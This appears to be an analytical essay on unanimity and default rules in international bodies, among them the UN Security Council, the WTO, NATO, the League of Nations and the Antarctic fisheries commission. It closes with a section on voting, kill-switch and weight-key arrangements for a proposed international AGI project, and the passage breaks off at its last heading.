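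The 2025 attempt to restore the sanctions succeeded. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also got four. The sanctions returned when the thirty-day notice period ended.

Snapback was due to expire with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Because the procedure took thirty days, the Europeans had to start it by 18 September. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in and resumed talks, but Iran did not meet their terms. The Europeans then had to choose between restoring all the sanctions and giving up the power to do so. A later deadline might have left more time to negotiate. Iran, Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had broken the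 deal themselves and had no right to use the procedure.

### The experts who went with the veto

Snapback also revived a panel of experts that the Council had created in 2010 to monitor compliance with the sanctions. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed extending it by a year. Eleven members supported the proposal, China and Russia vetoed it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026).

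Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that Russia objected to holding the meeting at all, arguing that the subject had left the Council's agenda when resolution 2231 ended in October 2025. China gave a political reason in the General Assembly's debate on 1 October. According to Global Issues, its delegate blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the deal and on American strikes on Iran during negotiations. The EU's delegate replied that the panel was needed more than ever.

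China and Russia could not block the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, but they ended independent monitoring of the sanctions by vetoing its renewal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions remain, because the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto any resolution to lift them. Iran benefited from the end of monitoring, and the speaker of its parliament praised the vetoes, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Russia, China veto rejects ‘political abuse’ of UNSC*).

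Governments may be able to replace some of the panel's work. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on North Korea, and later that year eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish evidence, but it lacks the UN's authority, and neither China nor Russia takes part.

### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

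Trade negotiators had tried a reversed default twenty years before the Iran deal. Under the GATT, the country that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's ruling. In 1993 and 1994, two panels ruled against Europe's restrictions on bananas from Latin America, and the European Community blocked both rulings.

Since 1995 the WTO has used negative consensus, under which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have never rejected one. The same rule covers setting up a panel and authorizing retaliation against a country that does not comply. The United States and several Latin American countries brought the banana case again under these rules. They won in 1997, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against about $191 million of European exports a year. The EU and the United States settled in 2001.

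Governments created the Appellate Body in large part because they were giving up their power to block rulings and wanted protection against bad ones. But they still required consensus to appoint its members, whose terms expired. The United States was therefore able to empty the body by blocking appointments, which deprived negative consensus of much of its force.

### Who gains from the default

The table compares the cases. The last column shows who can bring the default about by withholding agreement.

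| Case | Outcome if members do not agree | Who gains or gained | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Sahara mission, October 2026 | The mission ends | Morocco | Any permanent member, or any seven Council members |
| Iran expert panel, September 2026 | Monitoring ends but sanctions stay | Iran | Any permanent member, or any seven Council members |
| EU sanctions on Russia | The sanctions lapse | Russia, if they lapse; Hungary, from the threat | Any of the 27 governments |
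| Frozen Russian assets since December 2025 | The assets stay frozen | Ukraine and its supporters | The Commission, or enough governments to deny a qualified majority |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | UN sanctions return | The governments that wanted them back | A participant that complains, with a permanent member or seven Council members |
| WTO dispute rulings | The ruling stands | The country that won | The country that won |

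In the first three cases, those who wanted the measure to continue had to gather the votes, while in the last two, those who wanted to stop something had to gather them. The asset freeze went from the first kind of case to the second in a single day, though no government had changed what it wanted.

### Writing the rule

Anyone drafting a unanimity rule should therefore settle the default for each measure before arguing about who may vote. One way to choose is to assume members will deadlock, then compare the expected harm of letting the measure lapse with that of continuing it. Suppose a monitoring mission has a 90% chance of still being useful when its mandate ends, and that losing a useful mission does 10 units of harm while keeping a useless one does 20. The expected harm is 9 if the mission lapses and 2 if it continues, so it should continue. For emergency powers that could do great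 harm if they outlasted the emergency, the same calculation would probably favour expiry.

Letting a measure continue by default also has drawbacks. States may refuse to create a measure they can't get out of, and once it exists, those who benefit from it can block any improvement, which is the trap Scharpf described in the EU. A sensible compromise is to require unanimity to create a measure and a qualified majority to renew it. A reluctant government could still be outvoted later, but only if many others thought the measure worth keeping. Schäffer's conditions for ending sanctions are another option, though members would still need a way to decide whether the target had met them.

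The EU's budget has a softer default. If governments cannot agree on a new long-term budget in time, the spending limits from the old one's final year stay in force, and without an annual budget the EU can spend roughly a twelfth of the previous year's total each month. When Hungary and Poland vetoed the long-term budget in 2020, most farm payments would have continued under these rules, but new regional programmes and the pandemic recovery fund could not have started. Both countries stood to receive much of that money, so the delay hurt them too. A holdout has less leverage when the default keeps essential services running but leaves every member wanting a new agreement.

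Drafters also have to check everything a measure depends on, because an opponent who can't block the main decision will look for a part that still needs renewal. The sanctions on Iran came back automatically, but the experts who monitored them needed a new vote a year later. WTO rulings took effect automatically, but appointing the judges who heard appeals still required agreement.

Voting separately on separate questions would also help. In Western Sahara, the Council had to decide whether to keep observers in the territory and whether to endorse Moroccan sovereignty. The American draft put both into one text, much as the Sejm's laws passed or failed together. A standing rule that an existing mission continues on its old terms for six months after a failed vote would have kept the observers in place while the argument over sovereignty went on. It would also have weakened the United States'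 bargaining position, which depended on the approaching expiry date. Any permanent member can veto such a rule.

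## Where has unanimity worked, and what was different there?

The Sejm, the Security Council, the EU and the WTO cannot show how often unanimity fails, because people study them largely for their deadlocks. The data of Daßler and colleagues include 94 organisations that began with a unanimity rule. If ten of these had become paralysed and journalists had written only about those ten, readers would conclude that the rule always fails, although it had failed in about a tenth of cases. Other biases make unanimity look more successful than it is. An organisation can avoid deadlock by attempting very little, and one that achieved nothing may have dissolved before anyone studied it.

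NATO, the League of Nations, the early United States and the commission that manages Antarctic fishing are not a random sample either. But each reached some unanimous decisions and failed to reach others, so we can compare successes and failures under the same rule.

### NATO and Sweden's application

NATO has decided by consensus since 1949, and has grown from 12 members to 32 in that time. Officials often use what diplomats call the silence procedure, in which a draft takes effect unless a government objects before a deadline. Admitting a new country is harder, because every existing member has to ratify its accession.

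Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. By the end of September, 28 of the 30 members had ratified both applications, and only Turkey and Hungary had not. Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups that it regards as terrorist and to lift its limits on arms sales to Turkey. Finland joined in April 2023. Sweden passed a new anti-terrorism law and allowed the arms exports again, and the Turkish parliament approved its application in January 2024. Three days later the US government approved a sale of fighter jets that Turkey had long wanted. Hungary, whose government resented Swedish criticism of its democracy, approved Sweden's application in late February, days after Sweden agreed to sell it four fighter jets. Sweden joined in March, nearly 22 months after applying.

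Both holdouts had tied their consent to other demands and gained from it. But the delay to Sweden's NATO membership did limited damage, because the United Kingdom had promised in May 2022 to help Sweden if it was attacked, and the Swedish armed forces already worked closely with NATO.

NATO members have sometimes found a way around an objection. In early 2003 France, Germany and Belgium stopped NATO from planning the defence of Turkey in case of a war in Iraq. The other members moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and Germany and Belgium then dropped their objections.

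Consensus is easier for NATO because agreeing to a decision commits a government to little. Members choose which forces to contribute and pay for their own deployments, as Forethought notes, and even the mutual defence promise requires each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The United States also supplies so much of the alliance's strength that few members want to obstruct it for long. American power and a common adversary probably explain more of NATO's record than its voting rule does.

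### Japan's vote in the League Council

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, required its Council to be unanimous on most matters other than procedure. The rule did not always prevent action. When Greek troops invaded Bulgaria in October 1925, the Council told them to withdraw. Greece did so within days and later paid compensation. Britain, France and Italy all wanted the fighting to stop, and Greece was too weak to defy them.

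In September 1931 the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The following month the League of Nations Council voted 13 to 1 to ask Japan to withdraw by mid-November. Japan cast the only vote against, which defeated the resolution.

The League's founding treaty also had a procedure in which the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count. China used it, and in February 1933 the Assembly, where all members sat, adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. Japan's veto had delayed a formal condemnation, but after the report was adopted, Japan kept Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League.

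The Italian invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 is also evidence against blaming the voting rule. The League Council found Italy to be the aggressor without counting its vote, and some fifty countries imposed sanctions. They left out oil, which Italy's army most needed, because Britain and France did not want to drive Italy into an alliance with Germany, not because of a veto.

### Thirteen states and an import duty

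The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, could take effect only when all thirteen states had ratified them. Twelve had ratified them by early 1779, but Maryland held out because Virginia and other states claimed vast lands in the west. Maryland signed in 1781, after Virginia offered to give up its claims and the French envoy, whom Maryland had asked for naval protection, urged it to ratify. The western lands became common property. The holdout produced a better settlement, though ratification took more than three years.

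Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress needed the votes of nine states for major decisions such as treaties and borrowing, but any amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. Congress had no power to tax, so in 1781 it proposed an amendment that would let it collect a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island's assembly unanimously rejected the amendment in November 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its approval. James Madison complained in *The Federalist* that a sixtieth of the people had blocked what the rest wanted.

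Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years. New York was the last obstacle. Much of its revenue came from its own duty on goods landed in its harbour, and customers in New Jersey and Connecticut paid part of that duty. It attached conditions that Congress would not accept, and in early 1787 it refused to drop them. By then, Congress had stopped paying interest on its French loans.

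The convention that met in Philadelphia that year wrote a new constitution instead of amending the Articles by their own rule. The constitution would take effect among any nine states that ratified it, so Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, could not block it. Ten states had ratified by the time New York's convention voted in July 1788. New York could no longer preserve the arrangement it liked by refusing, and would have been left outside the new union. Its convention approved the constitution by 30 votes to 27. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, by 34 to 32, days after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade. The United States and the European Community used much the same method two centuries later, when they left the GATT for the WTO.

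### The Antarctic commission

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the fishing rules for the Southern Ocean. Its members, 26 countries and the EU, decide all matters of substance by consensus. They took the rule from the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties disagree about who owns parts of the continent and did not want to settle such questions by vote. Goldsworthy (2022), in *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR*, judges that consensus has largely succeeded in producing strong management decisions, despite recent failures. A performance review published by CCAMLR also concludes that consensus has worked over a long period, but that it may have had drawbacks.

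In 2009 the members promised a network of protected areas and created the first, south of the South Orkney Islands. The second, in the Ross Sea, took more than ten years of scientific planning and five of negotiation, according to *Reaching consensus for conserving the global commons*, which draws on interviews with delegations and observation of the meetings from 2012 to 2016. China and Russia blocked the plan until high-level diplomacy in 2015 and 2016 made an agreement possible, the University of Colorado newsletter Ogmius reports. The sponsors added a zone for krill research to satisfy China and an expiry date to satisfy Russia, according to Dialogue Earth. Protection ends after 35 years unless the members renew it, and fishing continues in about 30% of the area.

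Russia also had reasons for agreeing that were unrelated to fishing. According to the Wilson Center's *A Pyrrhic Victory in Antarctica?*, it wanted better relations with the United States and a reputation for cooperating. The paper nevertheless considers the final terms a strategic win for countries that want Antarctica's resources. *Drivers of consensus-based decision-making in international environmental regimes* also stresses politics outside the commission, along with leadership within it and members' concern for its future.

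The commission has not created a protected area since. Its 2026 meeting in Hobart ended on 30 October without one for the tenth year in a row (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The areas under discussion would cover 26% of the Southern Ocean (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Russia and China vetoed the proposals in 2025 (Mongabay 2025, *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules*). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the two countries now veto without looking for a compromise first.

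*Fit for Purpose* (2022), from the New Zealand research centre NZCGS, notes that Western countries had earlier used consensus in Antarctica to keep out potential new members. Even after Russia invaded Ukraine, the commission conducted most of its ordinary business as usual, according to a Wilson Center blog post.

Consensus has both weakened and protected the limits on fishing for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. In 2024 China and Russia blocked the renewal of a measure that spread the catch over several areas to keep ships from taking too much from one place. WWF's *Antarctic conservation takes a backward step* called this a substantial setback for managing the fishery. But the overall cap of 620,000 tonnes has no expiry date, and countries that want to catch more cannot raise it without the consent of those that want to catch less. *The krill crisis* (Walters,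 2026) reports that ships reached the cap on 12 August 2026 and that the fishery closed more than three months early for the second year running.

### Counting decisions and asking delegates

Cases like these can suggest why unanimity works or fails, but estimating its usual effect takes a larger sample. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) counted how many decisions the main bodies of 30 organisations took each year from 1980 to 2011. They drew the sample, half global and half regional organisations, at random from a standard list, with some adjustments for missing data. Because the EU takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission only about a dozen, they compared each organisation's output with its own past. They used an index of voting rules to track when members gave up vetoes, and checked whether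 output then grew.

Greater use of majority voting went with higher output in the long run. A move from the lower quartile of the voting index (0.12) to the upper quartile (0.37) went with a rise of 0.14 in the measure of long-term output. By comparison, the Lisbon Treaty's extension of majority voting raised the EU's score on the index from 0.22 to 0.27. The EU's long-term output rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, or about 120 more decisions. There was no general gain in the short term. In organisations that had mostly worked by consensus, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991, output tended to dip after a move towards majority voting.

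Vetoes also changed the effect of other reforms. Giving campaign groups, businesses and experts more access to meetings was associated with lower long-term output where members kept their vetoes, and with higher output where members had given up the most veto power. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that outsiders bring useful information and proposals, but a single government with a veto can stop them from being used.

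The long-term result is not very robust, since it loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out adjustments for events that affected all organisations in a given year, or for lasting differences between organisations. Growing agreement among members might also lead them both to adopt majority voting and to take more decisions, although the study controls for how similarly they vote in the UN General Assembly. Counting decisions also gives a minor declaration the same weight as a package of sanctions on Russia, which the EU adopts by unanimity.

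A survey of about a thousand delegates by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein comes closer to measuring results. Delegates from organisations that decide by consensus tended to rate their organisation's problem-solving lower. But delegates rated only their own organisation, and they may have applied different standards. Governments also tend to insist on unanimity for security, where problems are hard under any rule, which could also explain the lower ratings. In Forethought's summary, delegates gave higher ratings to regional organisations and to those with independent staff, and the voting rule is not among the things that affected how legitimate they thought their organisation was.

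In a more recent survey, from August and September 2025, 763 experts compared pairs of fictional organisations and judged which would better survive and do its job under pressure. Letting leaders take initiatives on their own helped most against gridlock, according to *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges*, by Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer, though this is expert opinion about imaginary cases. The same experts also rated 110 real organisations, and *Robust, effective and democratic global governance* reports that few scored well on effectiveness, robustness and democracy together.

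### When unanimity is the only rule members will obey

None of these studies measures whether members carry out what they decide. Maggi and Morelli model this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). In the main version of their model, a joint project succeeds only if every member takes part, and the members choose a voting rule before they know which projects they will like.

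Suppose a group has ten members, and each project brings a gain of 5 to each member that favours it and a loss of 7 to each member that does not. With six in favour, the group gains 30 and loses 28. With five, it gains 25 and loses 35. If a court could enforce the result, six votes out of ten would be the best rule.

Without a court, an outvoted member saves 7 by refusing to take part, but Maggi and Morelli assume that a refusal ends all cooperation. Suppose one project comes up each year and each member independently has an 80% chance of favouring it. The last column below gives the lowest weight members must put on next year's benefits, relative to this year's, for an outvoted member to obey.

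| Votes needed | Average yearly gain per member | Weight needed on next year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 2.64 | 0.73 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.56 | 0.82 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.54 | None |

The nine-vote rule is the hardest of the three to sustain. The single outvoted member still saves 7 by refusing, and it has less to lose because the group approves fewer projects. In the model, members should therefore choose either the best majority rule or full unanimity. Unanimity yields only a fifth as much here, but it works even among governments that care nothing about next year.

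Majority voting is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences and stable governments, and when decisions are frequent and the stakes are low. Maggi and Morelli show that a body can sensibly use majority voting for technical questions and unanimity for sensitive ones, as the EU does. Paying outvoted members also helps, although a member that favours a project may then vote no in the hope of compensation. Maggi and Morelli also suggest, without working it out, that where power is very unequal the best arrangement may give a veto only to the strongest members, as the Security Council does, since they have the least to fear if cooperation collapses.

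The historical cases fit the central idea fairly well. Japan defied the League and left after it was outvoted. The United States could replace unanimous amendment with a weaker rule partly because its new government had its own courts and customs officers and no longer depended on the states to carry out its laws. Krill, by contrast, are fished mostly on the high seas, where enforcement is difficult, yet the fishery closes when the catch reaches a cap that every member accepted.

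Whaling is a harder case for the model. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by more than the required three-quarters to suspend commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and kept whaling, and Japan left in 2019. But most other whaling countries stopped, and whale populations benefited without full participation. An extension of the model lets willing members go ahead without the rest on projects that do not need everyone. For such projects, a majority rule with a right to opt out may achieve more than unanimity.

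Maggi and Morelli also predict that organisations will move from unanimity to majority voting and never back, and say it is hard to think of a counterexample. That holds for most formal rules, but the GATT's drift to consensus and the Luxembourg compromise showed that practice can move back towards unanimity.

### Testing the conditions

People often suggest that unanimity works for small groups with similar interests, a narrow task and regular dealings, especially if objectors face consequences and the group can tolerate failing to agree. The table compares six decisions on some of these conditions.

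| Decision | Members with a veto | Default outcome | Cost of objecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation, 1777–81 | 13 | Congress carried on without a constitution | Goodwill of a wartime ally | Agreed after more than three years |
| Import duty, 1781–87 | 13 | States kept their own duties | Almost none | Failed twice |
| Withdrawal from Manchuria, 1931 | 14 | Japan's army stayed | Mostly reputation | Failed |
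| Ross Sea protected area, 2011–16 | 25 | The area stayed open to fishing | Better relations with the United States | Agreed after five years |
| Antarctic protected areas since 2017 | 25, later 27 | The areas stay open to fishing | Little | No agreement |
| Sweden's entry to NATO, 2022–24 | 30, later 31 | Sweden stayed outside with promises of help | Friction with allies and arms suppliers | Agreed after nearly 22 months |

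Thirty allies succeeded with unanimity where thirteen states failed, so size does not separate the successes from the failures, though it still matters over a wider range. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject anything below a certain share. If ten people dividing 100 each insist on at least 11, no division satisfies them all. In the model, such wasteful outcomes are always possible under unanimity, and efficient ones are possible only if the group is small enough and the declarations are sufficiently likely to bind. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with 195 member governments, approves summaries of climate science line by line by consensus. The summaries oblige nobody to do anything, and governments sometimes remove what they dislike, as they did in 2014 with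 charts of emissions by countries' income level.

Similar interests help if they extend to the question being decided. The thirteen American states had just won a war together and nearly all wanted the debts paid, but New York stood to lose its harbour revenue. Taking agreement as proof that interests were similar would be circular. The OECD is a group of 38 mostly rich countries that decides by unanimity. Forethought attributes its speed to its members being mostly aligned, but the OECD's policy recommendations are also non-binding, which may help explain the speed.

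A narrow task doesn't guarantee agreement, as the Antarctic commission shows. It may even make agreement harder, because members have fewer things to trade. Russia agreed to the Ross Sea deal in large part because it wanted things from the United States on other subjects. Repeated dealings don't separate the successes from the failures either. The Sejm met every two years for two centuries, and Hungary could hold out at one EU summit after another. In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority voting, rather than unanimity, depends on members expecting to keep dealing with each other.

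How much an objector stood to lose fits the table best. Maryland, Turkey and Hungary all had something to lose by holding out indefinitely, and in 2016 so did Russia. By 2022 Russia's relations with the West had become so bad that it had very little to lose from one more veto in Hobart. Rhode Island gave in when the Senate threatened its trade. But pressure strong enough to end an unreasonable objection can also end a reasonable one. Wicksell required consent because it is evidence that a decision leaves everyone better off, and consent given under such pressure is weak evidence of that.

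A tolerable default limits the harm while members disagree, though it does not make agreement more likely. Sweden could wait 22 months because other countries had promised to defend it, whereas each month of debate over Manchuria gave the Japanese army more time to establish itself there. The krill cap is the best default among these cases because it limits the catch for as long as members disagree, although since 2024 it has not controlled where ships fish.

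## What have designers of international AI bodies taken from this record?

The Antarctic commission can tolerate disagreement because the krill cap stays in force while members argue. In 1946, when governments first tried to put atomic energy under international control, nothing limited bomb-making while they negotiated. The veto was one of the main points of dispute in that attempt, and people who design international bodies for AI often start from it.

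### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the UN set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. A group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for the US State Department. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. The experts avoided the question of the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

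Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the Commission, kept the authority but left more of the work to private industry and added penalties. In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech that presented the plan, Baruch (1946) insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons. He wanted to remove the veto for this subject only. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he argued that this left the Security Council too little time for a long debate.

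Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the system with the veto intact. Gromyko argued that the American proposal undermined the unanimity of the five great powers, on which the Council's work was based, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

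Moscow's other main objection was that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States go on making bombs until a late stage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written for people working on AI, call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned a great deal in the early stages and then pulled out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

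### How the plan failed

On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system, that its terms on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first.

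The plan stalled because everyone knew that Moscow could veto it in the Security Council, as Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. Many accounts, including van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, instead say that a Soviet veto stopped it, and Zaidi and Dafoe place the December vote in the Council. That vote took place in the Commission, and the Soviet Union did not vote against the report. The formal veto came in June 1948, on an American draft approving the Commission's work. By then the plan had been effectively dead for more than a year, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history. For most of the plan's life the veto was therefore a hidden one, which tallies do not count.

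The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had never mentioned the veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure to have had several causes, any of which would have been enough. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets for them to bomb.

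Some of Baruch's American critics thought his clause on the veto was worthless as well as provocative. They argued that if a country broke the treaty and built bombs, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. Voeten later made this option of acting without the Council central to his model. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to trade it away.

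The episode therefore provides little evidence about how an atomic authority without a veto would have worked, because no such authority ever existed. The Soviet Union instead refused to join, a power that no voting rule can take away from a sovereign state. Baruch's demand may have made a refusal more likely, but the episode is weak evidence even for that, because Stalin had enough other reasons to refuse.

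The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took a more modest form. Its 35-member board decides most matters by majority, but if a state breaks the rules, the board can only report it to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. Forethought adds that the agency did not take a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, a pace that might be far too slow for AI.

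Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from 1946. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single body with a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make doing so politically easier. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on one case. Private companies do most AI development, and AI is harder to monitor than uranium.

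### What Forethought took from the older bodies

Forethought has done some of the most detailed recent work on voting rules for an AI body. Its survey of international organisations is a rough note, based on about twenty hours' work by someone who claims no expertise and relied heavily on conversations with language models. The survey is more useful for comparing organisations than as an authority on any one of them.

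Forethought describes much the same trade-off between unanimity and majority voting as Buchanan and Tullock. It finds that weighted voting attracts powerful states but lowers compliance and raises the risk that weaker members will be exploited. Organisations tend to apply their strictest voting requirements to decisions about money, security and changes to the founding treaty, whatever their ordinary rule.

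Developing members of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, would not accept weighted voting, and the United States stayed out. Forethought tentatively expects Western allies to be more willing to accept weighted voting, since the United Kingdom and the Netherlands both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. It concedes that this may hold only for lenders, or for bodies whose members put in a lot of money.

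In a note on the UN Charter, also about twenty hours' work, van der Merwe and Hadshar consider how much of the veto was inevitable. They think the great powers would almost certainly have had one, but that its wide use was less certain because it depended on early habits about which matters counted as substantive. They wrongly say that both superpowers were using the veto on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years; the United States cast no veto until 1970. The early Soviet vetoes of new members do fit their argument. If it is right, a founder who has to concede a veto should define its scope before anyone uses it.

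### The satellite precedent

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. In 1964 it formed Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules.

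Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. A limit on the votes of new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European government had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves. The Europeans could delay these decisions for two months but could not stop them if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States.

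This rule dealt with deadlock better than most rules in the older bodies, because an objector had time to bargain but could not hold out indefinitely. Members took most decisions without a vote. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Its members had agreed from the start to renegotiate the terms, and from 1973 the American share of the votes was capped at 40%. Intelsat never needed the Soviet Union to join, and the Soviet Union set up a small rival system in 1971.

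### Counting the votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own and jointly pay one or more companies to do it. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their role in making advanced chips.

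Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy non-voting shares. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

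The United States could therefore block anything, since the others have at most 48%. To pass a major decision, it would need almost 15 more percentage points, about as much as the other eight founders hold combined. It would also need five of those eight to agree, so any four could block the decision, however small their shares. An outside power that wanted to paralyse the project would have to win over Washington or several allied governments, whereas foreign powers needed to win over only a few deputies to paralyse the Sejm.

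These safeguards depend on how the votes are counted. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, which implies counting every share. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares were counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, more than two-thirds. The founders' separate approval would then be the only check, but the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share, even to amend the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight in a rough draft, but under that count it would turn a limited American lead into full control.

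MacAskill also wants physical protection in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If each leader could use these switches alone, any founder could stop the project, which would amount to a unanimity rule enforced by hardware. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests as an alternative that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

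The founders would also split the key to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They would use a method called Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is one point on a random curve and each of the nine founders receives a different point. To require six founders to unlock the weights, the curve would be a polynomial of degree five. Any six points determine that curve completely, but five leave every possible key equally likely, so no group smaller than six could unlock the stored weights. The protection is weaker once the model is running, because the computers then need the weights in usable form, and half of those computers would be in the United States.

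### Why not the United Nations

MacAskill prefers this arrangement to a UN-led project because it is more feasible, concedes less to authoritarian governments and is less prone to deadlock in the Security Council. The Council's record supports the last point, particularly when a permanent member's own interests are at stake. The plan keeps the great-power veto but gives it to one country instead of five.

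Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further argument for a small group. If the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government, the worst outcome would be rule by one person. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, and extending representation to all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

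The calculation measures how many moral views the project would take into account, not how safe people outside the group would be. For them, a coalition that ignores their interests may be little better than a single ruler. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the members would have lowered their own decision costs by leaving out the people who bear much of the external cost.

MacAskill concedes much of this. Forethought calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. It would be less legitimate than a UN project and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. Compared with regulated private companies, it could concentrate power, invite abuse of that power and slow innovation. In a footnote to the newsletter version, MacAskill says he has become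 more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

He also proposes that the terms be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The draft treaty does not specify what happens if members fail to agree on one. If the first terms simply continue, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every alternative, as in Scharpf's joint-decision trap. The United States did give up its majority in Intelsat, but at that time it still needed its partners' ground stations and goodwill. A country with a machine that could do almost all work might need very little from its partners.

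### The case for keeping everyone's consent

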